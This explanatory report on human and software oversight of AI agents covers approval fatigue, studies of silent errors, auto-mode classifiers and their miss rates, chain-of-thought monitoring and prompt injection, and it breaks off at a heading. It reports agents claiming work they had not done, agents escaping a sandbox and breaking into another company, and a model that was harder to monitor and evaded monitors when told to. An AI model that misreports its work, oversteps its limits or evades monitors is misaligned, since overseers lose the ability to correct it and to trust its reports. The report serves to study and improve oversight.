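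The paper also describes habits that weaken oversight. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. This bias is stronger when people see the suggestion before forming their own view, because they tend to anchor on it. Approval fatigue sets in when an agent asks for permission so often that the user stops reading the requests. These problems need different solutions. Sending fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but it won't help a user who reads a confident summary carefully and believes it.

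Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could feed back into the models. Developers often train and evaluate agents on signals from users, including their approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward smooth summaries over accurate ones. The paper presents this feedback loop as a possibility and doesn't show that it has happened.

Evidence that using agents weakens people's ability to oversee them is still limited. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of lost skills in other kinds of automated work, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay differs from overseeing an agent, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how well someone finds errors. They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results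 for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person is supposed to authorise as they happen. This is a good reason to expect overseeing agents to be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

### Errors that pass the checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people on six short Python programming tasks. Participants asked a coding agent to write each program and could then read, edit and test it. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two others it had an error that caused an automatic check to fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent error, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the check. The researchers told participants beforehand that the check covered only basic functions and did not prove the code was correct.

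Participants readily identified the visible failures, as expected, since they could not hand in a task until the check passed. They fixed the silent errors in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%).

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example in the instructions or testing with a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see it at once, because the total should have been zero.

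Most participants tried to check the code. The researchers traced how far the participants' checks got in each of the 71 tasks with a silent error.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more errors in other ways. In 23 tasks they made only general checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five tasks a result on the screen exposed the error, but they did not realise what it meant.

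Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was right. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 errors they failed to fix. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. This suggests slower work is more careful, although fixing an error also takes time.

The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent errors, compared with 17% for the six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so the study gives no sign that heavy delegation quickly wears down people's judgement. But the study was small, and a single session can't show the effects of years of delegation.

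Participants saw their results after the first three tasks. They fixed 51% of the silent errors in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They checked about as often as before, but more of those checks addressed the actual requirements. Practice may explain part of the improvement. If the feedback helped too, employers could improve oversight by showing people what they missed, though someone would have to find those errors first.

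The researchers also found signs that alertness fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. The lower figure comes from only six people, so the researchers treat the drop as suggestive.

These results may not carry over directly to other work. A programmer can run code with a few test values, while someone checking a contract or an expense claim often has no equivalent test, which should make silent errors harder to find. But participants had little at stake. One said the tasks didn't feel important enough to deserve more effort, and an accountant responsible for a payment might check more carefully. The 39% figure also depends on which errors the researchers planted, since the success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

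### Reviewing a computer-use agent

A computer-use agent leaves a long record of actions, explanations and screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people find errors using such records. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which users can edit an agent's plan, take over its browser and approve important actions. They ran three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. Eight people took part in both of the first two.

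In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. For one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the basket on the screen held only two.

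The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was used with different tasks, which may account for some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart can encourage this mistake because it shows a sensible sequence of steps without showing whether the agent carried out each one properly.

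In the third study, the researchers compared the standard display with a combination of the checklist and links to the relevant parts of the record. Each participant judged eight finished answers, half of which were wrong. The table gives the effect sizes as Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

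| Measure | Standard display | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when they missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

With so few people, these estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for accuracy and speed both include zero, and the interval for confidence starts at about zero. The difference in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. The published averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The new interface therefore did not help them catch more errors, and its slight advantage came from participants accepting two more correct answers than they did with the standard display.

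The rise in misplaced confidence may have come from the checklist. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the account wrongly described as met received a green tick. Such a list makes the account faster to read but provides no independent evidence that it is true. Participants also wanted to know what the agent had failed to find and which other sources it could have used.

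### Good intentions and hidden failures

People often say that they would check an AI system's work. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked 56 people at an Italian technical university to watch seven short videos. After each video, they read an answer, supposedly from a multimodal model, to a question about the order of events, and said how they would use the system to summarise a similar video. Across 392 trials, they chose to use it and verify the result in 59%, to do without it in 29%, and to delegate fully in 12%. Even when their trust was high, they wanted to keep some control in 79% of cases.

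These statements were about a future task that nobody had to do. In the programming study, participants did make extra checks in 65 of 71 tasks and still missed most of the silent errors, so people who verify as they said they would can still miss errors.

The video study also suggests that people may hand over more control as they get used to a system. The odds that a participant would choose a greater degree of delegation rose by 22% with each successive video, so by the seventh they were about 3.3 times what they were at the first. Trust did not show the same trend, and the study can't separate the effect of growing familiarity from that of tiredness. Participants who also saw an editable diagram of the events in the video were more willing to delegate, but the diagram did not reliably bring their delegation into line with their trust. As with the green ticks, a more detailed display may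 reassure people without making them better judges. However, the groups were small and uneven.

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and used a language model to find 6,623 accounts from users whose agents had handled delegated work in ways they did not expect. In about 10% of these, the agent had reported doing something it had not done. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after claiming to have updated it.

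The researchers then asked 73 experienced users to rate how serious different failures were and how easy they would be to notice. Users generally expected the more serious kinds of failure to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing, on a scale from −1 to 1. For example, they rated bypassing a security control among the most serious failures and expected it to be hard to notice, while an agent's excessive flattery is visible in every reply.

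This is worrying for anyone who relies on an overseer to notice failures, but the ratings are impressions, and the researchers did not test whether people could detect the failures. Five of the 17 people who rated security bypasses said they had experienced one, but the other 12 may not have had one or may not have noticed it. People may also consider a failure more serious because it would be hidden from them.

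### What an acceptance rate can show

Usage data cover far more people than these experiments, but they show only what users did, not whether they were right. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how they supervise, in effect from in the loop to on the loop.

That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Experienced users may give the agent harder jobs, where it needs more correction, or they may interrupt because automatic approval has let it go further in the wrong direction. The data also leave out errors that nobody noticed, because those didn't lead to an interruption.

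Anthropic later reported, in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), that users accept 93% of permission requests. This could indicate approval fatigue, but it could equally mean that most requests are harmless. Three imaginary users show how little one can infer from the figure alone. Each receives 1,000 requests and refuses 70, so all three have an acceptance rate of 93%.

| User | Harmful requests received | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests accepted |
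|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads some requests | 200 | 60 | 10 | 140 |
| Refuses at random | 10 | 1 | 69 | 9 |

The 93% figure shows that users grant about 13 requests for each one they refuse, which supports Anthropic's view that agents should ask less often about harmless actions. To find out whether people are reading the requests, researchers would have to examine a sample of accepted requests and count how many should have been refused. Decision times would also help, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get quicker while the acceptance rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex.

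Users' complaints are inconclusive too. Mittal and colleagues found 276 reports of agents taking important actions without asking and 81 of agents asking needlessly. Users are more likely to post angrily about an unwanted action than about an unnecessary question, so these counts are a poor measure of how often each happens.

Averages also combine people who supervise in different ways. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people as each completed 20 web tasks with an agent. One group rarely stepped in. A second stepped in often and passed control back and forth with the agent. A third stepped in early and briefly, then handed the task back. A fourth usually waited until late in the task and then finished it themselves. Someone in the fourth group may follow the work closely but interrupt as rarely as a person who has stopped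 paying attention.

### The cost of checking every step

An overseer could try to avoid missing anything by reviewing each action, but this can take almost as long as doing the job. If an overseer spends 15 seconds on each of the 318 actions that Claude Opus 4.7 averaged per task on OSWorld 2.0, the review takes

$$318 \times 15 \text{ seconds} = 4{,}770 \text{ seconds} \approx 80 \text{ minutes}$$

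A skilled person needs about 96 minutes to do the median task without an agent. If the overseer spends 15 seconds on each action, delegating the task saves at most 16 minutes, and at 18 seconds it saves nothing. This comparison is rough because it uses the average number of actions but the median task time, and the 15 seconds is an assumption. An overseer can skip past a pause while a page loads but may need several minutes to check one clause in a contract.

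The calculation also leaves out the cost of failure. Suppose the agent completes a task with probability $P$, the review takes $R$ minutes, and the overseer has to do the whole task by hand, in $T$ minutes, whenever the agent fails. Delegation then saves time on average only if

$$R + (1-P)\,T < T, \qquad \text{or} \qquad R < P\,T$$

If review takes 80 minutes and the task takes 96, the agent has to succeed more than 83% of the time for delegation to be worthwhile. At 44.3%, the best published success rate on OSWorld 2.0, the overseer can spend at most about 43 minutes on review, or eight seconds per action. An overseer could often repair the agent's work instead of starting again, which would make delegation more worthwhile. But the formula also assumes that the overseer catches every failure, and the experiments give little reason to expect that.

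Checking only the finished work takes much less time. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants took just under four minutes per answer, though their tasks were simpler than those in OSWorld 2.0 and the researchers asked them to aim for five minutes or less. Even so, participants accepted almost half of the wrong answers. Checking at the end is also too late to stop an email or payment that the agent has already sent.

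### Remedies and how well they work

Mitchell and colleagues propose measures for the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. To counter automation bias, a system can prompt overseers to write down their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, and to state what assumption an important approval rests on before they give it. To reduce fatigue, an organisation can require approval only for consequential decisions, group related changes into one review, and give overseers breaks or rotate them between tasks. Employees can keep up their skills by regularly doing the job without AI.

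An overseer who has to meet a production target has a reason to approve everything. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and assigning the review to someone who doesn't benefit when the agent's output is accepted. These changes could cost more than redesigning a screen, because they give people time to disagree with the agent.

An employer could also plant known errors in an agent's output to measure the share that overseers catch, which the acceptance rate doesn't measure. A precise estimate takes a fair number of planted errors. If an overseer finds 18 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate still runs from about 68% to 99%. The planted errors need to be as subtle as real ones, and someone has to remove any that the overseer misses before they cause harm. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance,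 and that employers may use the data for other purposes, such as judging staff performance.

The paper is a position paper and doesn't test these measures. Several draw on earlier research, but no one has tested them together. Users may also resist some of the measures. The paper cites initial evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce their over-reliance on AI.

Some experimental evidence supports interfaces that keep the agent's plan in view. *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a computer-use system that lists its completed and remaining steps. The user can edit the remaining steps, type an instruction, or mark the correct button on a screenshot. The system then proposes a revised plan for the user to approve and leaves the completed steps as they are. A user who sees the agent choosing the wrong menu can therefore correct that step without restarting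 the whole job.

The researchers ran the system without help on 38 tasks that an earlier Claude model had failed. It failed or only partly succeeded on 26. When the first author stepped in to guide it, 23 of the 26 runs improved, and 17 of those became complete successes. The first author stepped in about twice per task, for less than 30 seconds each time. Correction therefore took around a minute, compared with 80 minutes to review every action, but this doesn't include the time spent watching for the right moment to step in.

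Venkatesan and colleagues acknowledge that this is an upper limit on what ordinary users could expect. The person making the repairs had helped to design the system and already knew that the agent had failed these tasks. Some runs might also have gone better on a second attempt without any help. The results show that a person who knows where an agent is going wrong can often fix the problem quickly, but not that a visible plan helps anyone find the error. In the Magentic-UI studies, one of the main reasons people gave for accepting wrong answers was that the process looked reasonable.

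Another approach is to predict when a user will want to step in, so the agent can pause then. Huq and colleagues trained models to do this using the recorded web tasks. Their best models predicted interventions over 60% more accurately than the same models without the training, and users rated agents with this ability 36.8% more useful. An agent that pauses at the right moments could reduce approval fatigue. But the models learned from cases where people chose to intervene, so they are probably weakest on errors that people fail to notice.

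## Whether software can do the supervising

Because of approval fatigue and the time careful review takes, developers have handed much of the supervision to monitors, software that checks an agent's actions in place of or alongside a person. A monitor doesn't get tired, and in one large test it stopped dangerous commands far more often than people did. But the best-documented monitors read commands as text, so they are little help when an agent works by clicking on a screen.

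### Why developers hand over approvals

For a long time, users of coding agents mainly had to choose between approving almost every command by hand and switching the checks off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to approve some commands automatically, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks turned off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes similar habits among OpenAI's own staff. A sizable minority let Codex, the company's coding agent, automatically run any command that began with the word "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

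A monitor can remove most interruptions without removing the checks. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking permission. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but a second agent reviewed them instead, approving 713 and refusing seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

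### How auto mode decides

Anthropic launched its own version, auto mode, on 24 March 2026, as Willison noted that day in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design. Some actions skip the monitor, including reading files and editing files in the project folder, because the user can review those edits later. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a second language model that decides whether each one may run.

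The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, because a persuasive but wrong explanation could sway its decision. It also doesn't see the agent's tool results, since a web page or file might contain a prompt injection. A separate filter scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious. The classifier got worse at catching agents that overstepped their instructions when Anthropic tried also giving it the explanations and tool results.

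Much of the classifier's job is deciding what the user has authorised. A user once asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete them. Auto mode would block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code tells the agent to look for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the run if the session has no user interface. If the check fails to return a verdict, Claude Code refuses the action, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

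### What the error rates mean

Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary actions by its employees' agents, on real cases of overreach, and on invented attempts to send private data outside the company.

| Test | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Action let through | 6.6% | 17% |
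| 1,000 invented data leaks | Action let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate matters most for unattended work, and it is also the least certain figure. It amounts to about nine misses out of 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

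Suppose that an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten of them are dangerous. The expected errors are

$$9{,}990 \times 0.004 \approx 40 \text{ harmless actions blocked}$$

$$10 \times 0.17 = 1.7 \text{ dangerous actions let through}$$

The classifier would block about 48 actions, only eight of them dangerous. If its true miss rate is between 9% and 30%, it would let one to three dangerous actions through. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those actions are. They could be as minor as an unwanted change to a test file or as serious as deleting a customer database, which could close a business.

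The second stage is designed to trade some safety for convenience. In this example, the first stage alone would block about 850 harmless actions and let through fewer than one dangerous action. Adding the second stage prevents about 800 of those mistaken blocks but lets through roughly one more dangerous action. OpenAI made a similar choice with its automatic code reviewer, accepting more missed problems in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a system that is slow or noisy.

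In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, for example, had not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A model that is better at spotting dangerous commands won't necessarily be better at judging whether the user has agreed to them, because that depends on what the user meant.

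### Compared with human review

In its account of the original design, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission checks. It said the mode was arguably a step backwards for people who approved every action carefully, and warned against using it to replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Later tests suggest that few people review so carefully. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Reviewers like these would let through eight or nine of the ten dangerous actions in the earlier example.

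The published counts also suggest that a person would add little to the monitor. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it caught. The testers and auto mode together would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than auto mode alone. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too, so a hurried human check is a weak backup for a monitor.

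However, the testers were not working on their own projects, and a wrong approval had no consequences for them. Engineers guarding their own company's database might do much better. They would need to catch more than about 83% of overreaching actions to beat the miss rate Anthropic first reported, or more than 89% to beat its later result.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users choose their own mode and may keep manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026, but still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

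### What is left for the overseer

Once a monitor handles the approvals, the overseer mainly sets the policy, deals with the cases the monitor sends back, and checks the monitor's decisions.

Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that an organisation sets the policy by describing in ordinary prose which servers, websites and storage it trusts and what the agent must never do. Because the classifier interprets these descriptions, it can apply them to situations that nobody listed, but it can also misread them. The overseer can set firmer limits with fixed rules that always block an action or always require a person's approval, regardless of the classifier's decision. An instruction given in conversation, such as "don't publish until I've checked", is less reliable because the software may drop it when condensing a long session.

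The software refers few cases to a person, and those are usually awkward. In OpenAI's illustration, the agent consults the user three times in 10,000 actions, and each time the user has to work out what it has been doing before answering. The overseer therefore gets little practice at the decisions the software couldn't handle, which is Bainbridge's irony again. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of asking for clarification. That suits a routine coding job, but an agent filing an expense claim would be more likely to guess which hotel nights were for work.

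Auditing has to cover the actions that the monitor allowed. Claude Code keeps a list of recent refusals, which helps users find harmless actions that its classifier blocks too often. But the list can't reveal a dangerous action that went through, and finding one by random sampling is slow. In the example above, an auditor who checked 500 randomly chosen allowed actions would have about an 8% chance of finding a dangerous one.

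An auditor would do better to start with the actions that the first stage flagged and the second stage cleared. By the same figures, these would number about 810 and include roughly one of the 1.7 dangerous actions that got through. The auditor could therefore expect to find more than half of the monitor's misses by reading about 8% of the actions it allowed.

### When the monitor has to see the screen

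A command to delete a folder names the folder, but a computer-use agent's command may contain only a position on the screen. A click there could close an advertisement or send a payment, so a monitor that reads only the command can't distinguish between the two.

Auto mode's classifier reads commands but not their output, which protects it from hostile content. A monitor with the same design could not tell what an agent was clicking on, because a screenshot is also output. Developers can give the monitor the screenshot, but that exposes it to whatever an attacker has put on the page. Or they can ask the agent to describe what it is clicking on, but then the monitor has to rely on the agent's description.

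Companies still ask people for some of these permissions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that requests to use an application on the user's screen go directly to the user rather than to the monitor for Codex. Anthropic's *Computer use safety* says that Claude also asks before it uses each application. But this permission is broad, since a user who lets an agent use an email program may have agreed to let it both read and send messages. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its apps for individual and team subscribers, but its published test results cover only Claude Code.

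*CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) tested whether five models could tell if a computer-use agent had finished its task, given the task description and a screenshot of the final screen. The two best models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were right about 90% of the time on Mac tasks but only 71% and 75% on Windows tasks. Both models date from 2024, so current ones may well do better. The study tested only whether the task was complete, not whether the agent had done any damage along the way.

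Some of the difficulty would remain for any model, because a single screenshot can't show that an agent saved a file in the wrong folder or sent the same email twice. A monitor would do better with images from before and after each action, if it can tell what changed. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) tests this ability by asking models to put three shuffled screenshots from one recording in the right order. In a harder version, one image comes from a different recording, similar to an old window appearing in the agent's records.

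Robots leave even less time for checking. A robot that receives 50 movement commands a second gives a monitor 20 milliseconds for each, too little for a large model to study a camera image and reason about it. The image also may not show that a pan is hot or that a grip is slipping. Some limits work without a person or software interpreting the scene, such as restricting a robot to approved procedures or fitting it with interlocks that physically prevent certain actions. Zhu and Cai suggest that a laboratory system with both may deserve more trust than a seemingly less dangerous agent with unlimited network access.

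### Mistakes that agent and monitor share

A second check is most useful when it fails in different cases from the first. If an agent misreads a blurred receipt as $2,853.99 instead of $2,353.99, a monitor built on the same model may misread the image the same way.

*CUAAudit* did not compare agents with their monitors, but its results allow a rough estimate of how often two monitors were wrong together. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be their accuracies and $p_o$ the share of tasks on which they agreed. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share on which both are wrong is

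$$w = \frac{p_o + 1 - a_1 - a_2}{2}$$

Sumyk and Kosovan report agreement as Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The table converts κ to $p_o$ using an assumed chance agreement of 50%. If both models usually answered "not done", for example, they would have been wrong together more often than the table shows.

| Test | GPT-4o accuracy | Claude 3.5 Sonnet accuracy | κ | Both wrong if errors were unrelated | Both wrong, estimated |
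|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 91% | 89% | 0.76 | 1% | 4% |
| OSWorld | 77% | 79% | 0.71 | 5% | 15% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 71% | 75% | 0.66 | 7% | 19% |

The two models were both wrong on the same task about three times as often as they would be if their errors were unrelated, even though different companies built them. An employer who used both models and sent only their disagreements to a person would refer about 17% of the Windows tasks. On another 19%, both models would give the same wrong verdict, so the task would not be referred.

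The two models' shared mistakes may come more from the evidence than from the models themselves. Both judged from the same screenshot, and if it didn't show an important fact, neither could take that fact into account. Marking errors in the benchmarks may also have caused correct judgments by both models to be counted as wrong.

An agent and its monitor may have more in common than these two models did. Anthropic's classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, but when that model is unavailable, the classifier usually falls back on the agent's own model. It still reads less than the agent and has a narrower task, so it won't repeat all of the agent's mistakes, but it may repeat those that come from a shared misunderstanding, such as a wrong idea of what a command does.

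Giving the supervising software different evidence from the agent's helps more than giving it a different model. Zhu and Cai recommend comparing the state of the outside world with what the delegator wanted. After a payment, a simple program could fetch the amount and recipient from the bank's records and compare them with the invoice data. This check wouldn't be affected if the agent misread a screen, but neither the agent nor the check would detect a wrong figure on the invoice itself.

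### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor that reads it might learn why an agent is about to do something that looks harmless. In 2025 several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called this a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. OpenAI has also said that reading its models' reasoning helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour.

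Auto mode's classifier ignores the agent's reasoning, but Anthropic regards checking actions and checking reasoning as complementary. A check on actions can stop a harmful command even if the reasoning gives no hint of it, and a check on reasoning can reveal a bad intention behind actions that look innocent. Neither helps much when the agent misreads what is on the screen, because an agent that misreads a receipt, for example, will write the wrong figure in its reasoning too.

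In September 2026 this kind of monitoring became less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought, was less likely to include signs of misbehaviour there, and sometimes avoided detection when testers told it to.

OpenAI stressed that most of this evidence came from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade its monitors. It found no sign of secret messages in the reasoning, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. But Astra's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model was also harder to monitor on the company's standard evaluations.

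OpenAI also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but hard to interpret alongside the other finding. If the flagging depended partly on the models' reasoning, some of the drop could be due to Astra's reasoning revealing less. To separate this effect from a real drop in misbehaviour, researchers would have to judge the same tasks by what the models did.

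Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra's use of looped transformers, which run information through the same parts of the network repeatedly before the model writes anything. The outside experts Fortune quotes feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. They did not claim that the technique necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

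OpenAI still monitors Astra's reasoning and has extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to every customer task where the model uses tools. It also concludes that developers need auditing methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

### Who checks the monitor

The developers currently do most of the checking, often with help from other models. A model graded the harm in Anthropic's comparison of real sessions, and Claude Code offers AI feedback on the rules that users write for its classifier. If these models misclassify the same kinds of action, an error can pass through every layer of checking and still produce good scores. At some point a person has to establish independently what the agent did and whether anyone had authorised it.

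Outside testers can help check supervising software. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Keeping some attacks secret from the developer is good practice because it shows whether a fix works beyond the examples that prompted it. But Anthropic still chose the tester and published the results itself.

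Organisations that use agents could test a monitor as they might test an overseer, by planting known dangerous actions, in this case in a copy of their systems. To estimate a miss rate of about 10% to within three percentage points, at 95% confidence, they need

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{0.03^2} \approx 384 \text{ cases}$$

This is more than seven times the number of real cases in Anthropic's first test. The result would also apply only to the version tested. Anthropic measured the 17% miss rate when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and has since replaced that model with Sonnet 5 and changed many of the rules. An organisation that relies on the monitor would have to repeat the test after each change, and an outside examiner would need to know when one had happened.

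## Keeping a system within its authority and stopping it

Detecting a dangerous action helps only if something contains the damage or someone can stop the agent in time. Limits such as narrow permissions apply from the start, while a stop command works only if someone decides to use it. Both protections failed at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents in a security test escaped their isolated environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI staff had investigated an alert about the test and let it continue.

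### Limits and what they leave open

The most basic way to limit an agent is to withhold permissions. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its current task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. An agent filing an expense claim might be able to read one folder of receipts and save a draft in the portal, but not send email or make payments. This protects everything outside the task, but the agent can still make mistakes within it, such as entering the wrong hotel nights. Narrow permissions are also harder to set for a computer-use agent, which can usually click anything its user could.

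An agent also needs its own identity. If an agent that makes payments logs in with an employee's password, the bank's records show the employee making every payment, and the employer can't cut off the agent without locking out the employee. A separate account with credentials that expire solves both problems, although knowing which agent acted doesn't establish whether the action was right.

Isolation confines an agent to a sandbox, which has to restrict both file and network access. Otherwise, the agent might send someone a confidential file it can't alter, or delete the file without needing a network connection. The weak points are usually the services the agent needs for its work. For example, a coding agent has to install software packages, so developers connect it to a package store, and a flaw in the store can let the agent escape the sandbox.

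Spending limits cap the money, computing time or number of actions an agent can use. A cap on each payment is not enough. If an agent makes $r$ payments an hour of value $v$, and nobody notices a problem for $t$ hours, the loss is

$$L = \min(r\,v\,t,\; C)$$

where $C$ is a cap on the total. Thirty payments an hour of $500 each, unnoticed for three hours, cost $45,000. A total cap of $2,000 would keep the loss to $2,000. But no spending limit prevents a single email from disclosing a customer's medical records.

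Developers can also make actions reversible by saving drafts, keeping deleted files for a month or holding payments for a day. This works only if someone notices a mistake before the period ends, and silent errors can easily last longer. Backups can restore a deleted database, but some actions, such as publishing a password, can't be undone.

Checkpoints make the agent wait for a person's approval before certain actions. Someone has to foresee which actions need approval, and several steps that each look harmless can together cause harm. A checkpoint also achieves little if the person approves requests without reading them.

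A stop command should work from outside the agent, by ending its processes and revoking its credentials, because a message asking the model to stop works only if the model follows it. The command also has to reach every copy of the agent and any other agents it has started, and even then it doesn't undo what the agent has already done.

### Instructions from someone else

All these limits work best when the agent is following its delegator's instructions, but prompt injection can redirect it. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one sequence of tokens and can't reliably distinguish the two. If a web page contains an instruction to forward the user's documents, the model may treat that as part of its task.

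An attacker doesn't need a password to misuse the permissions a delegator gave an agent, only a way to put content where the agent will come across it. If the agent acts on that content, the bank receives a valid login, the payment is below the limit and the log records the right agent. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it for someone who has none.

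Multimodal agents can receive injected instructions in more forms than text-only agents can, including in a scanned receipt, an advertisement or the soundtrack of a video. A filter that searches only text will miss these instructions, and a person may overlook faint writing that a model can read. Zhu and Cai point out that an injection can redirect the mouse-and-keyboard interface the agent uses to operate ordinary software.

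Developers can train models to ignore such instructions and can scan incoming content, but attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Limiting what a misled agent can do is therefore important. An employer could give one agent the receipts but no access to the portal or the bank, and have it pass only dates and amounts, in a fixed format, to a second agent. A receipt containing malicious instructions could still cause the first agent to report a false amount, but the fixed format would keep those instructions from reaching the second agent.

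### The off-switch game

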